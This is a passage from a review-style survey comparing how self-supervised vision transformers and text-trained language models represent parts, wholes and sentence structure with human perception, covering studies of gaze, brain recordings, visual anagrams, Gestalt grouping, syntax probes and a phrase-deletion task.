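The kind of readout is a better candidate explanation. The two-layer readout can combine the two patches' values in more complicated ways than Li and colleagues' quadratic probe, so it may recover information from MAE that the probe misses. This can't be the whole explanation either, because MAE also ranked in the middle of the nine networks when Adeli and colleagues used plain similarity, without a readout.

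The use of a central dot in one study may also matter. This dot always lay on the object at the centre of the picture, which was probably often the main object. MAE's attention outlines the main object about as well as DINO's does, and a network that only marked patches as belonging to the main object could do well on many of these trials. Such marking would help much less with Li and colleagues' pairs, which came from anywhere in the picture.

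The other difference is how the networks received the pictures. To give every network the same grid of patches, Li and colleagues enlarged the photographs for CLIP and cut them into smaller crops, which they give as an example of how they treated the networks other than DINOv2. Patches in different crops can't exchange information. A label-trained network could still recognise a car in each crop and link the patches by category, but a network that relied on the surrounding picture would have more difficulty linking them.

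All of this is conjecture, since none of the papers tests it. The two studies also used networks of different sizes, base in one and large in the other, and the reported figures may contain a mistake. Li and colleagues' earlier figures put MAE ahead, as in the dot experiment, although Singal's result supports their later ones. Running both readouts on the same networks and the same pairs would resolve much of this uncertainty, especially if the first dot were not always at the centre.

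### Where people look

People who watch the same film tend to look at the same places at the same time, so gaze is useful for comparing them with a network. *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) reports on 36 small transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers, half trained with DINO and half with labels, all on the same 1.28 million pictures. This tests the effect of the training task more cleanly than comparing ready-made networks that learned from different data.

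Each layer of these networks has six attention heads. The researchers treated the patch that received most of the class token's attention in a head as that head's gaze position. They ran a 77-second video through the networks one frame at a time and compared these positions with the recorded gaze of 104 people, including adults and children with and without autism. For each pair of viewers, human or artificial, they calculated the median distance between the two gaze positions over the whole video. They used these distances to calculate how far each viewer was from the typical person.

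Heads from the DINO networks were much closer to the typical person than heads from the label-trained networks were. The best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks did not differ significantly from adults without autism, and no other group of networks came as close. However, the researchers used only the five heads in each network that were closest to people. A 12-layer network has 72 heads, whereas a person has only one gaze, so this selection weakens the claim that the DINO networks look where adults look. The contrast between the two training tasks is still sound, because the researchers selected heads from the label-trained networks in the same way.

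The most human-like heads were usually not in the last layers. In the 12-layer DINO networks, the typical head was closest to people in layers 8 and 9. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore examined 144 heads from two late layers in each of the 8- and 12-layer DINO networks and sorted them by how similar their attention maps were. The heads fell into three clusters:

- 24 heads attended to a central point of a figure, usually the face of the main character. These heads were the closest to human gaze.
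- 92 heads spread their attention over whole figures, with sharp outlines.
- 28 heads attended mostly to the background.

The clusters also appeared in photographs of animals, including fish and a beetle. Although a face is part of a body, the attention maps don't link the first two clusters as a part and its whole. The second cluster can cover the bodies of all the characters in a scene at once, and its map doesn't show which face belongs to which body. The clusters divide a scene into figures and background, and pick out one important place among the figures.

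Faces may simply be useful for telling pictures apart. In a random sample of 1,000 pictures from the training collection, Yamamoto and colleagues found recognisable human faces in 98 and animals with recognisable heads and faces in 388. They suggest that the networks developed a face detector because a feature present in about half of all pictures provides the most information. They didn't train networks on pictures without faces to test this.

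The heads' attention differed clearly from human gaze in some ways. Heads in the first cluster attended to faces for a median of 92% of the viewing time, compared with 65% for adults without autism, and attended to mouths much more than people did. In a clip of two boys talking, adults switched their gaze between the boys four times, while the heads attended mainly to one boy. The networks received each frame separately, so they had no information about movement, which people use to follow a conversation.

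A repeat of the comparison used 200 film clips and 63 other adults. The DINO networks' attention again matched people's gaze in dramas with human actors, but less so in cartoons and least in nature films. Models trained on records of human gaze matched people in all three genres. Unlike the DINO heads, however, these models did not pick out the odd item in simple test patterns, such as a shape of a different colour from the rest. So a network can match where people look without having learned to see as they do.

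### The order of layers and the order of brain areas

Visual information first reaches the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the head, and later reaches areas further forward. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, asked whether the layers of DINOv3 follow a similar order. They used two sets of recordings of people looking at photographs. Functional MRI, from eight people, locates brain activity quite precisely, while magnetoencephalography (MEG), from four people, gives its timing.

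For each layer, the researchers looked for a table of weights W that turns the layer's activity X into a prediction of the brain activity Y, by minimising

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small. The predictions were then tested on pictures that had not been used to find the weights. Their correlation with brain activity, averaged over the locations measured with MRI, was 0.09 for the trained network and 0.03 before training. At the best location, it was 0.45.

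To compare the order of the model's layers with the order of processing in the brain, Raugel and colleagues found the layer that best predicted each brain location. Early layers tended to be best for locations near V1 and late layers for locations further away, with a correlation of 0.38 between layer and distance. They acknowledge that distance from V1 is only a rough guide to when an area becomes involved. The correlation with timing was stronger, with later layers best predicting later brain activity. The paper reports this correlation as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a figure caption.

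Stacking layers does not produce this order by itself. Before training, both correlations were negative, so the deepest layers tended to match the earliest responses. During training, the network came to resemble V1 and its neighbours first and areas at the front of the brain later. This is a little like how the tree-trained transformers learned the lowest levels of the tree first.

However, a model whose layers match the brain's processing stages in order may still not represent parts as people do. A late layer may predict activity in a late brain area because both respond to an object's category, or because both are insensitive to its exact position. Either would produce the right order without any representation of parts. A model may also represent a wheel and a bicycle at the same stage. In *Teaching Matters*, parts and objects were clearest at about the same depth.

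Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same design, each on 10 million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training on everyday photographs gave the best match with the brain, but training on satellite or cell images also improved the match, including the order of the stages. Microscope images of cells contain no wheels, faces or handles, so a network can come to resemble the order of human visual processing without learning the parts of everyday objects.

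The recordings are also too coarse to show how the brain represents a particular part. A more direct test would change the parts in a picture while keeping the whole the same, then change the whole while keeping the parts, and check whether each change has the same effect on the network as on the brain. Raugel and colleagues studied only DINOv3, which they call "hierarchical by design", so other kinds of network may not show the same order.

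### Judgements about kinds of object

Another way to compare networks with people is to ask which pictures seem alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such judgements to study both fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, and coarse ones, such as between animals and vehicles. They argue that image networks do not capture all the levels at which people organise concepts. They trained one network to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust others, which then agreed better with people.

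The levels in that work come from the kind-of hierarchy, and its judgements compare whole pictures, so it gives no direct evidence about how people or networks divide an object into parts.

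## Whether the arrangement of parts matters to the model

Cutting a photograph of a bicycle into sixteen squares and shuffling them keeps the same bits of spoke, tyre and frame but changes their configuration, which includes where each part lies in relation to the others. People notice the change at once, but a network that had only a list of the parts could not, because the list would be the same for both pictures.

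A network can recognise many objects from such a list. It could look for evidence of a bicycle in each small area of a picture and add up the results:

score(bicycle) = Σ_i evidence for "bicycle" in area i

If a model classifies an image by adding up evidence from separate areas, rearranging those areas doesn't change the sum. BagNets, a family of convolutional networks, work much like this, because their units respond only to areas up to 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 33-pixel version classifies 61% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A network can therefore do fairly well on ordinary photographs with very little information about how the parts are arranged.

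### The earlier case against networks

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that convolutional networks could name some objects from their silhouettes, so texture wasn't their only cue. The networks did much worse when the researchers made the outlines jagged, which spoils the local shape but keeps the overall one. They did better when the parts were in the wrong places, whereas people do better with the jagged outlines.

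Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, ran a similar test with animal silhouettes. They cut each animal across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which kept most of the local outline. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks, according to a summary in EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change a symmetric shape, and that a plain silhouette can hide small differences in configuration.

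*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) reviews these and other failures. The most relevant comes from an experiment on relations between parts. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to identify objects by their parts and the relations between them, then showed them two kinds of variant. In an example built from connected lines, one variant moves a single line from above its neighbour to below it, changing a relation but few pixels. The other moves two lines and changes more pixels, but every line that was above another stays above it. People often mistook the second kind for the original, but rarely the first. Networks that had learned the same objects mistook both kinds for the original, even after training on such relations.

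Some evidence pointed the other way. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that convolutional networks are sensitive to the stable properties of edges by which Biederman's geons differ. This concerns the shapes of parts, but not how they fit together. In a published reply to Bowers and colleagues, Schrimpf and others object that the critics offer no better model and avoid public benchmarks. But a benchmark can't settle the question about relations unless it includes pictures in which only the relations change. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) still uses the failure on relations as a leading example.

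Most of the networks in this literature were convolutional and trained to classify labelled pictures. Bowers and colleagues mention self-supervised networks only to doubt that self-supervision is the right starting point. They and Baker and Elder wrote before DINOv2 appeared, so their evidence is a poor guide to how self-supervised transformers behave now.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

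Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures that consist of the same sixteen square pieces but show different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. They used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps:

1. The program starts with noise and picks a way of reordering the sixteen squares.
2. The diffusion model calculates a change that would make the picture look more like a wolf.
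3. The program reorders the squares, and the model calculates a change that would make the reordered picture look more like an elephant.
4. The program puts the second change back into the original order, combines it with the first and applies the result.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the noise has become a picture.

All the animals have the same black paint texture on a grey background. There are nine kinds of animal and 72 pairs. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

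configural shape score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs

Guessing among nine animals would get both pictures in a pair right 1/9 × 1/9 of the time, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72. A network that used only a list of the pieces would get no pair right, because it would give the same answer to both pictures, though it could still identify half of the individual pictures correctly.

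For comparison, people saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues report that the best networks came close to the human score, which they plot on a chart without giving the number.

The pieces in the two pictures of a pair differ slightly by the time they reach a network. The researchers crop the pictures from 256 pixels wide to 224, which trims a strip from every piece along the edge. Joining the pieces also creates new local features at the seams. BagNets could in principle use both clues, but the three versions got only one, two and four pairs right, so small local clues probably don't help much.

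### Which networks recognise both animals

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. DINOv2 and two families that learned from captions, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, scored highest. The table gives seven examples, with the number of pairs calculated from the percentages.

| Network | Training | Pairs right, of 72 | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Match pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8 |
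| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Match pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Mainly self-distillation | 44 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary positions | Predict human labels | 37 | 51.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Predict human labels | 17 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Predict human labels | 12 | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 (convolutional) | Predict human labels | 4 | 5.5 |

SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 name ImageNet photographs about equally well (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. With only 72 pairs, a single network's score could easily be off by ten percentage points. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99.

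The score makes the gaps between networks look wider because a pair counts only if both pictures are named correctly. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, a score of 23.6% would mean naming 49% of single pictures correctly, and 61.1% would mean 78%. The label-trained transformer and ResNet-50 also got far more pairs right than they would by guessing, so they must be using the arrangement of parts to some extent, though perhaps only within moderately sized areas.

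The configural shape score differs from an older test that uses pictures combining, say, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The older test measures which cue a network prefers, so a network can improve by getting worse at using texture. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks prefer shape much more often but hardly changed their configural shape scores.

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training that makes local views agree with global ones. DINOv2 learns to match small crops to larger ones, and a network trained with captions may receive a crop paired with a description of the whole picture. They think MAE's task of restoring pixels is not enough on its own. This is plausible, but they compared existing networks trained on different data, which could also explain the differences in scores.

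Their own test of position information shows that the training task isn't everything. With rotary positions, the network rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the patch's position, whereas the standard design only adds position information at the start. The product that determines attention then becomes

q_i · R(j − i) k_j

where R is a rotation that depends only on the offset from patch i to patch j. In label-trained versions of ViT-B/16, this raised the score from 23.6% to 51.4%. Another way of encoding relative positions gave 38.9%. So a network can become much more sensitive to arrangement without self-supervision, if its attention has direct access to the offsets between patches.

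### Blocking attention to distant patches

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14 one layer at a time to find out whether the model needs to combine information from distant patches. One mask let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps along the rows and columns, and the opposite mask let it attend only to patches further away. The class token could always attend to everything.

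Blocking distant patches greatly reduced the configural shape score and changed the class token, most of all in the middle layers. Blocking nearby patches had little or no effect. Blocking distant patches did less harm in the ordinary ViT-B/16, which scored much lower to begin with. In another experiment, on four sizes of DINOv2, the researchers blocked distant patches in every layer before or after a chosen one. The middle layers again mattered most to the final class token.

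These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a probe would be that the network uses information from beyond a patch's immediate neighbourhood. But only 13 of the 256 patches are within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself, so the first mask removes about 95% of what a patch could attend to and the second about 5%. A fairer test would let each patch attend to just 13 distant patches.

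"Distant" also covers quite short distances here. The crop leaves the four middle pieces whole, and each is between four and five patches wide, so two patches three steps apart can lie in the same piece. The masks show that DINOv2 needs more than the nearest patches, but they don't isolate the relations between pieces. It would also help to know how much the same masks reduce recognition of ordinary photographs.

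### From pieces to whole shapes

If a network starts with local features and later represents the overall shape, the two pictures in a pair should be alike in its early layers and less alike in later ones. Doshi and colleagues tested this with 60 examples of each of three comparisons:

- a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces
- a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces
- two wolves made of different pieces.

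In EVA-CLIP, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar embeddings in the early layers. Just after the middle of the network, the two wolves became more similar than the wolf and elephant made of different pieces. By the last layers, the two wolves were the most similar pair, and sharing pieces no longer affected how similar the wolf and elephant were. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the largest effect throughout the network.

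Across all 86 networks, those with higher configural shape scores had last-layer embeddings that depended more on the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less on the pieces (−0.70). The same was true within the DINOv2 family, with correlations of 0.94 and −0.86, but there were only eight versions of DINOv2.

*Visual Anagrams* concentrates on how the network combines patches. *When Models See Wholes* (2026), a later conference abstract by the same researchers, adds that networks with high scores preserve the geometry of the patches' positions into deeper layers, while the patches' content takes on more information from its surroundings. Such a network could keep track of where something is while revising its representation of what it is, for example by treating the same black curve as part of an ear in one picture and part of a foot in the other.

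A part-whole hierarchy needs more than this change from local to global. Someone who recognises the elephant can still point to its trunk, whereas EVA-CLIP's final embedding of the picture hardly reflects which pieces the picture contains. The individual patches may still carry that information. Two pictures of wolves also share a category, so their similarity is evidence about categories as well as shape.

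The order of the layers resembles Biederman's sequence from parts to objects more than Navon's from the whole to the details, but these experiments don't test whether the whole takes precedence in Navon's sense. A direct test would use his letter figures and check whether the interference between large and small letters is as unequal in a network as it was in his subjects.

### Gestalt rules in self-supervised networks

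*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether MAE follows the rules by which people group what they see. One of its drawings was the Kanizsa triangle, which has three black discs, each with a wedge missing, and people see a triangle between them that nobody has drawn. The activity of certain attention heads separated the triangle from the background when the wedges lined up, but showed no triangle when they didn't. MAE also treated the dots along a curve as one line, grouped squares that were close together, and represented convex shapes as figures and concave ones as background. These results come from chosen heads and a few drawings, so they show that such patterns can occur, but not how common or how human-like they are.

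The same researchers also designed a test with numbers. It presents one ordinary picture and two scrambled versions, which a program generates so that they have the same local features in different places. The network's choice is the picture whose embedding differs most from the other two:

difference(i) = average over the other pictures j of [1 − similarity(i, j)]

Thirty-two people did the same task, completing 16,800 trials in all. On each trial, they had 800 milliseconds to look and another 1,200 to answer. Most label-trained networks did worse than people. MAE and CLIP did much better than the label-trained networks, and some networks did better than people.

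A network can score above people on this test without working as they do. The test is also easier to pass than the anagram test, because a network only has to represent the intact picture differently from two scrambled ones. It could do this by detecting that the scrambled pictures look unnatural, without recognising what the parts form.

This may partly explain why MAE does so well here but isn't among the best networks in Doshi and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning may also contribute to the difference. Li, Wen and colleagues found that further training on labels made networks much less sensitive to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues got MAE's answers from a classifier fine-tuned on labels, and if the fine-tuning also changed the network, it may have lowered MAE's score. The two studies also got different results from keeping only the most active units in each layer, which restored sensitivity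 in the scrambling test but had no effect in the anagram test.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) is a more systematic study of 25 networks, including MAE, BEiT and three generations of DINO. The researchers trained a linear probe for each network on photographs to tell patches of the main object from patches of background. They then tested the probes, without further training, on pictures in which they had replaced every texture with a random one. Probes for several networks did just as well on these as on the originals, so those probes can't have depended on texture.

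Tests with artificial shapes showed which cues the probes depended on. Like people, almost all networks treated a surrounded region as the figure, and most did the same with the convex side of a curved border. The results for parallel edges were ambiguous because simple rules based on a region's size or position did about as well. Symmetry, which also makes people more likely to see a region as a figure, had no clear effect. Larger networks generally did better. Networks trained to restore hidden patches did best overall, and those trained to recognise objects did worst, with one clear exception.

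Convexity matters to parts because Hoffman and Richards's rule divides objects where their outlines bend inwards. But the probe classifies only which side of a border is the figure. A network could favour the convex side as the figure without dividing the figure into parts where its outline bends inwards.

Evidence for the other rules is less consistent. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, describe earlier findings on grouping by nearness as mixed and say researchers still debate how far networks complete missing contours.

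### Objects in broken outline

Networks have failed most clearly at contour integration, which means joining separate pieces of an outline into one shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and more than a thousand networks on pictures of objects broken into disconnected fragments. People remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, but most networks were close to chance.

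*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The objects came from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. People first saw a highly fragmented version, then less and less fragmented ones until they could name the object. Some versions used short lines that followed the direction of the outline, and others used directionless dots.

Biederman's subjects needed this ability to name drawings with gaps in the middle of their lines. A network can apparently respond to the continuity of a contour, as some attention heads do, without being able to recognise an object from broken contours. However, the result covers many kinds of network, so it doesn't establish that self-supervised transformers in particular lack this ability, and they may be among the exceptions.

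### Sensitivity to arrangement and relations between parts

Biederman's theory requires more than different responses to different arrangements. A network could tell his cup from his pail, which differ only in where the arc joins the cylinder, in at least two ways:

- It could store the overall shape of each, as a template. Moving the arc changes the overall shape, so the network would respond differently without representing the arc as a part.
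- It could represent the cylinder, the arc and the relation "on the side of". The same relation would then apply to other parts, such as a block with an arc on its side.

Both methods would work on visual anagrams. The pieces are squares cut without regard to anatomy, so a network doesn't need to find a leg or an ear to recognise the animal. Doshi and colleagues say that they studied the configuration of whole objects and did not directly test how objects are composed of parts. Their results are therefore good evidence that DINOv2 is sensitive to arrangement and uses information from beyond a patch's neighbours, but not that it represents relations between parts.

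Hummel and Stankiewicz's variants could help separate the two methods. A researcher could give DINOv2 the original objects and both kinds of variant, and compare the embeddings without further training. If the network resembled people, its embedding of the original would be closer to that of the variant that preserves the relations, even though that variant differs from the original in more pixels.

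A second experiment could test whether the network represents a relation the same way for different pairs of parts. Researchers would train a probe to distinguish "above" from "beside" on some pairs, then test it on new ones. The boards experiment used the same approach to separate objects from positions. If the probe succeeded, researchers could change "beside" to "above" inside the network and check whether a classifier's label for the picture changed from "cup" to "pail".

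## Sentences and knowledge of parts in text-trained transformers

A model trained only on text receives no images, but sentences have parts too, since words group into phrases, which nest inside longer phrases. Text also contains many statements about the parts of things, for example that a cup has a handle. People understand both kinds of structure, so researchers can compare models with people on either.

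The parts of a sentence are easy to confuse with the parts of the objects it describes. In "The wheel of the bicycle squeaks", the phrase "the bicycle" is part of the phrase "the wheel of the bicycle", but the wheel itself is part of the bicycle. A model could divide this sentence into phrases perfectly without encoding anything about how bicycles are built.

### A tree in the distances between words

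Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a language model's embeddings contain a tree that links all the words in a sentence. Each link joins two closely related words, such as a verb and its object, and one of them is the head of the other (*Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*). In the example, "squeaks" is at the top, "wheel" depends on it, and "bicycle" depends on "wheel". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, which can differ a lot from their distance in the sentence.

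| Pair of words | Positions apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| wheel, squeaks | 4 | 1 |
| wheel, bicycle | 3 | 1 |
| bicycle, squeaks | 1 | 2 |

The probe of Hewitt and Manning tries to recover the last column from the embeddings h of the words:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

B is a table of weights that the probe learns from sentences with known trees and then applies unchanged to every sentence. It selects and mixes the directions in which two words' embeddings should differ if the words are far apart in the tree. A second table is for depth. The squared length of a word's embedding, once transformed by this table, gives the number of links between that word and the top of the tree.

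Squaring the distances makes it possible to fit a tree into ordinary space. If "squeaks" is at (0, 0), "wheel" at (1, 0) and "bicycle" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 from "squeaks" to "wheel", 1 from "wheel" to "bicycle" and 2 from "squeaks" to "bicycle", as in the tree. Without squaring, the last distance would be 1.41. The same method works for a tree of any size if each further link gets a new direction at right angles to the others.

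Hewitt and Manning found suitable tables for BERT, a transformer trained to restore masked words, and for ELMo, an older design that is not a transformer, but not for their baselines. Because one fixed table has to work for all sentences, the probe has limited capacity to compute the trees itself, though control tasks would be a stricter check. The result became a standard example of a network encoding structure without being trained on trees, but it shows only that the trees can be read from the network's representations.

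These trees also have no node for a phrase. They represent "the wheel of the bicycle" as the word "wheel" and everything that depends on it, much as one patch has to represent a whole wheel in DependencyViT's trees.

### Finding a tree without supplying one

Hewitt and Manning's probe can find only the kind of tree it was trained on. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, instead searched for the tree that best described a transformer's own processing. They started from the fact that a process that builds a sentence strictly from the bottom up must represent each phrase without using the words outside it. If it combines "red" and "apples" into a phrase, for example, its representation of "red apples" can't depend on the rest of the sentence.

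Murty and colleagues measured how far a transformer departs from this on a given phrase by comparing two embeddings of the phrase. One came from the ordinary network. For the other, they stopped the phrase's words from attending to any words outside it, starting at a chosen layer.

context effect(p) = 1 − similarity(p in its sentence, p with outside words blocked)

A program then splits the sentence in two and keeps splitting the pieces until only single words remain. At each step, it chooses the split that keeps the context effects small. The resulting tree is the network's tree projection.

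As a made-up example, the sentence "red apples fell" has only two possible trees, one that groups "red apples" and one that groups "apples fell". Suppose the context effect is 0.05 for "red apples" and 0.35 for "apples fell". The program chooses the first tree, which has the smaller effect. The network's tree score is the average over all trees minus the value for the chosen tree, or 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Subtracting from the average prevents a network that ignores context altogether from getting a high score, because all trees would fit it equally well.

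The best of several trees usually beats the average even if the differences between them are random, so a positive score means little by itself. The evidence comes from how the score changes during training.

### More tree-like with answers than without

Murty and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks in which the network has to turn one sequence into another:

- COGS, where the network translates artificially generated English sentences into logical formulas
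- M-PCFGSET, where it carries out nested instructions, such as reversing a list and then repeating it
- GeoQuery, where it translates questions about American geography into database queries.

Each network had an encoder to process the input and a decoder to produce the output. The researchers analysed eight encoders with two, four or six layers, and seven became more tree-like during training. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the tree projections also grew closer to the correct trees.

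They compared this with an ordinary probe that learned to output the correct trees. For the four-layer encoder on COGS, the probe's accuracy hardly changed after 4,000 training steps, while the tree projection kept improving. Apparently, a tree can be readable early while the network's processing is still becoming more tree-like, just as objects on the boards were readable before they dominated the embeddings.

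The researchers also added random noise to one word and measured the effect on another. In six of the eight encoders, noise in a word from the same phrase had a larger effect than noise in an equally distant word outside the phrase. With phrases from random trees, the two effects were about equal. These results agree with the tree projections but don't independently support them, because the program had chosen phrases that outside words affected little.

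More tree-like networks were also more accurate on new combinations of familiar words, which the boards experiment did not test. Murty and colleagues trained a four-layer network five times on COGS and five times on GeoQuery, saving copies during training. Across these copies, the tree score was a better predictor of accuracy on new combinations than accuracy on ordinary test sentences was. But this is a correlation among networks at different stages of training, so it doesn't show that tree-like processing causes the improvement.

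All of these networks had learned from correct answers. To test whether self-supervision has the same effect, the researchers trained five encoders to restore masked words on COGS and GeoQuery. None of the encoders' tree projections moved closer to the correct trees during training. The paper's text implies that three of the five encoders became more tree-like, but a figure caption gives the number as two.

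The paper's finding of little compositionality applies only to the encoders trained on masked words, not to transformers in general, and Murty and colleagues limit even this conclusion to small amounts of data. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks learned much larger trees without being given answers, but from billions of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li also used probes, which can find a tree in a network whose processing is not strictly bottom-up.

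The tree score could miss some human-like processing for the same reason. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that idioms, pronouns and ambiguous words need context. A reader who uses the word "fishing" elsewhere in the sentence to work out that "bank" means the side of a river still groups words into phrases, but the tree score would count the influence of "fishing" on a phrase containing "bank" as a departure from the tree. The method also depends partly on known syntax. In the networks that learned from answers, the researchers chose the layer at which blocking began by checking which choice agreed best with the correct trees.

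### The same puzzle for people and models

In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) compared people and language models on a task that neither was likely to have practised. They describe a character, John, who speaks oddly and turns "She had an idea" into "she had". The person or model then has to guess how John would say another sentence, such as "We put some orders together".

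John has left out a phrase, "an idea", but nobody mentions phrases or deletion. Someone might infer that he leaves out the last two words and answer "We put some", or infer that he leaves out a phrase and answer "We put together". Liu and colleagues classified each deleted string by whether it was a constituent, a group of words that forms a unit in the sentence's syntax tree.

One version used English and Chinese sentences with the same structure and word order. The table gives the share of all trials in which the deleted words formed a whole phrase. The people were native Chinese speakers, and some of them did the task in English, their second language.

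| Language of the task | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 87% |
| Chinese | 97% | 43% |

All four rates were above chance, which Liu and colleagues estimated by deleting random strings of neighbouring words. A random string can easily be a phrase in a short sentence. "John found the cat" contains five strings of two or three neighbouring words, and two of them, "the cat" and "found the cat", are phrases. ChatGPT was close to people in English but far below them in Chinese. Invalid answers, such as those that added words, counted against it, so it didn't necessarily break up a phrase in all of the trials outside the 43%.

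People and ChatGPT also deleted whole phrases more often than chance when the sentences came from newspapers and magazines, and when the demonstration removed other kinds of phrase. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results. The ChatGPT model tested was a version of GPT-3.5, and all five models are now several generations old.

### Which phrase to delete

More than one answer can be a whole phrase. If John turns "She had an idea" into "she had", he could be deleting a noun phrase or whatever phrase comes directly under the verb phrase. The first rule would turn "She waited for the bus" into "She waited for", and the second would turn it into "She waited".

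People and ChatGPT both mostly followed the second rule in English and leaned towards the first in Chinese. The difference remained when the sentences had the same structure and word order in both languages. Native Chinese speakers followed the second rule when they did the task in English, so the preference depended on the language of the task.

Neither rule is more correct, so it is hard to explain this agreement by saying that people and models both found the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that both start their analysis from larger units in English and from smaller ones in Chinese, but the deletions don't test that explanation.

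The researchers then used the task to reconstruct whole trees. They paired one test sentence with many demonstrations, collected the strings that people or ChatGPT deleted, and searched for the tree whose constituents matched as many of these deletions as possible. Suppose that in 1,000 trials with "John found the cat", the deleted string is "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] has the first two strings as constituents, so it matches 97% of the deletions. The tree [[John found] [the cat]] matches only 56%.

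For both people and ChatGPT, the best trees explained about 80% of the deletions. The search returns a tree for any collection of strings, so Liu and colleagues also reconstructed trees from random deletions. The trees from people and from ChatGPT explained more deletions and shared more phrases with the linguists' trees than those from random deletions did.

This is evidence of nesting as well as grouping. A model that only divided the sentence into a row of short chunks could delete "the cat" but would not be expected to treat "found the cat" as another unit. But the researchers used people's answers to reconstruct trees for only 12 sentences per language, and each person saw a sentence with just three demonstrations. The trees describe the group's combined choices and may not match the tree any one person had in mind.

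### Differences that the deletions reveal

Liu and colleagues also tested sentences whose grammar allows two structures but whose meaning favours one. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", the scar probably belongs to the rat, so "the rat with a scar" is a sensible phrase. In "The guy caught the rat with a trap", the guy used the trap to catch the rat, so "the rat with a trap" is not a sensible phrase.

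Native English speakers deleted such strings about equally often whether or not they made sense as a phrase. People who spoke English as a second language deleted them more often when they made sense, and ChatGPT deleted them slightly more often when they did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that native speakers and ChatGPT relied mainly on syntax, but neither group of people showed ChatGPT's slight tendency to delete the less sensible strings more often.

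They also argue that models actively use a tree-structured representation. The deletions show that information about phrases affects what a model writes. But the researchers had no access to the network's internals, so they could not identify the representation responsible or change it to see whether the deletions changed as predicted.

The comparison with a simpler network supports the claim less than it might seem to. This network received information about each word and its position, but had not previously been trained on sentences. After one demonstration, it deleted whole phrases about as often as expected by chance. On the first version of the task, it needed about 50 demonstrations to do so as often as people and ChatGPT. Almost any network without experience of language would fail after a single example. A better comparison would be a network that had learned from a lot of text but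 could represent only flat groups of words.

ChatGPT's training was also not purely self-supervised, since its developers trained it further to follow instructions. Testing a model on the same task before and after this extra training would show whether predicting text is enough to do the task.

Harder tests have found larger differences between models and people. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* tested sentences in which a word must be linked to a gap much later. In "the mechanic who the cyclist said that the repair had annoyed", the reader must link "who" to the gap after "annoyed" to understand that the mechanic was annoyed. Many linguists think this link passes through an intermediate position at the start of the clause "that the repair had annoyed". People process the gap more easily when a clause comes between it and "who" than when a noun phrase does,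 as in "the mechanic who the cyclist's remark about the repair had annoyed". Three next-word prediction models did not show this advantage. The tests covered only English, and the paper leaves open whether larger models or other training would do better.

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* compared models with brain activity on pairs of sentences chosen to be hard for any model that ignores sentence structure. On these pairs, sentence similarities in the transformers' hidden layers correlated negatively with those in the brain. The best match came from a model built to represent who does what to whom. This information could also be read from the transformers, but it did not organise their embeddings as it seems to organise brain activity. These roles are a different kind of structure from nested phrases, but the finding is a reason not to infer from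 similar answers in the deletion task that people and transformers share a representation.

### What older models knew about parts

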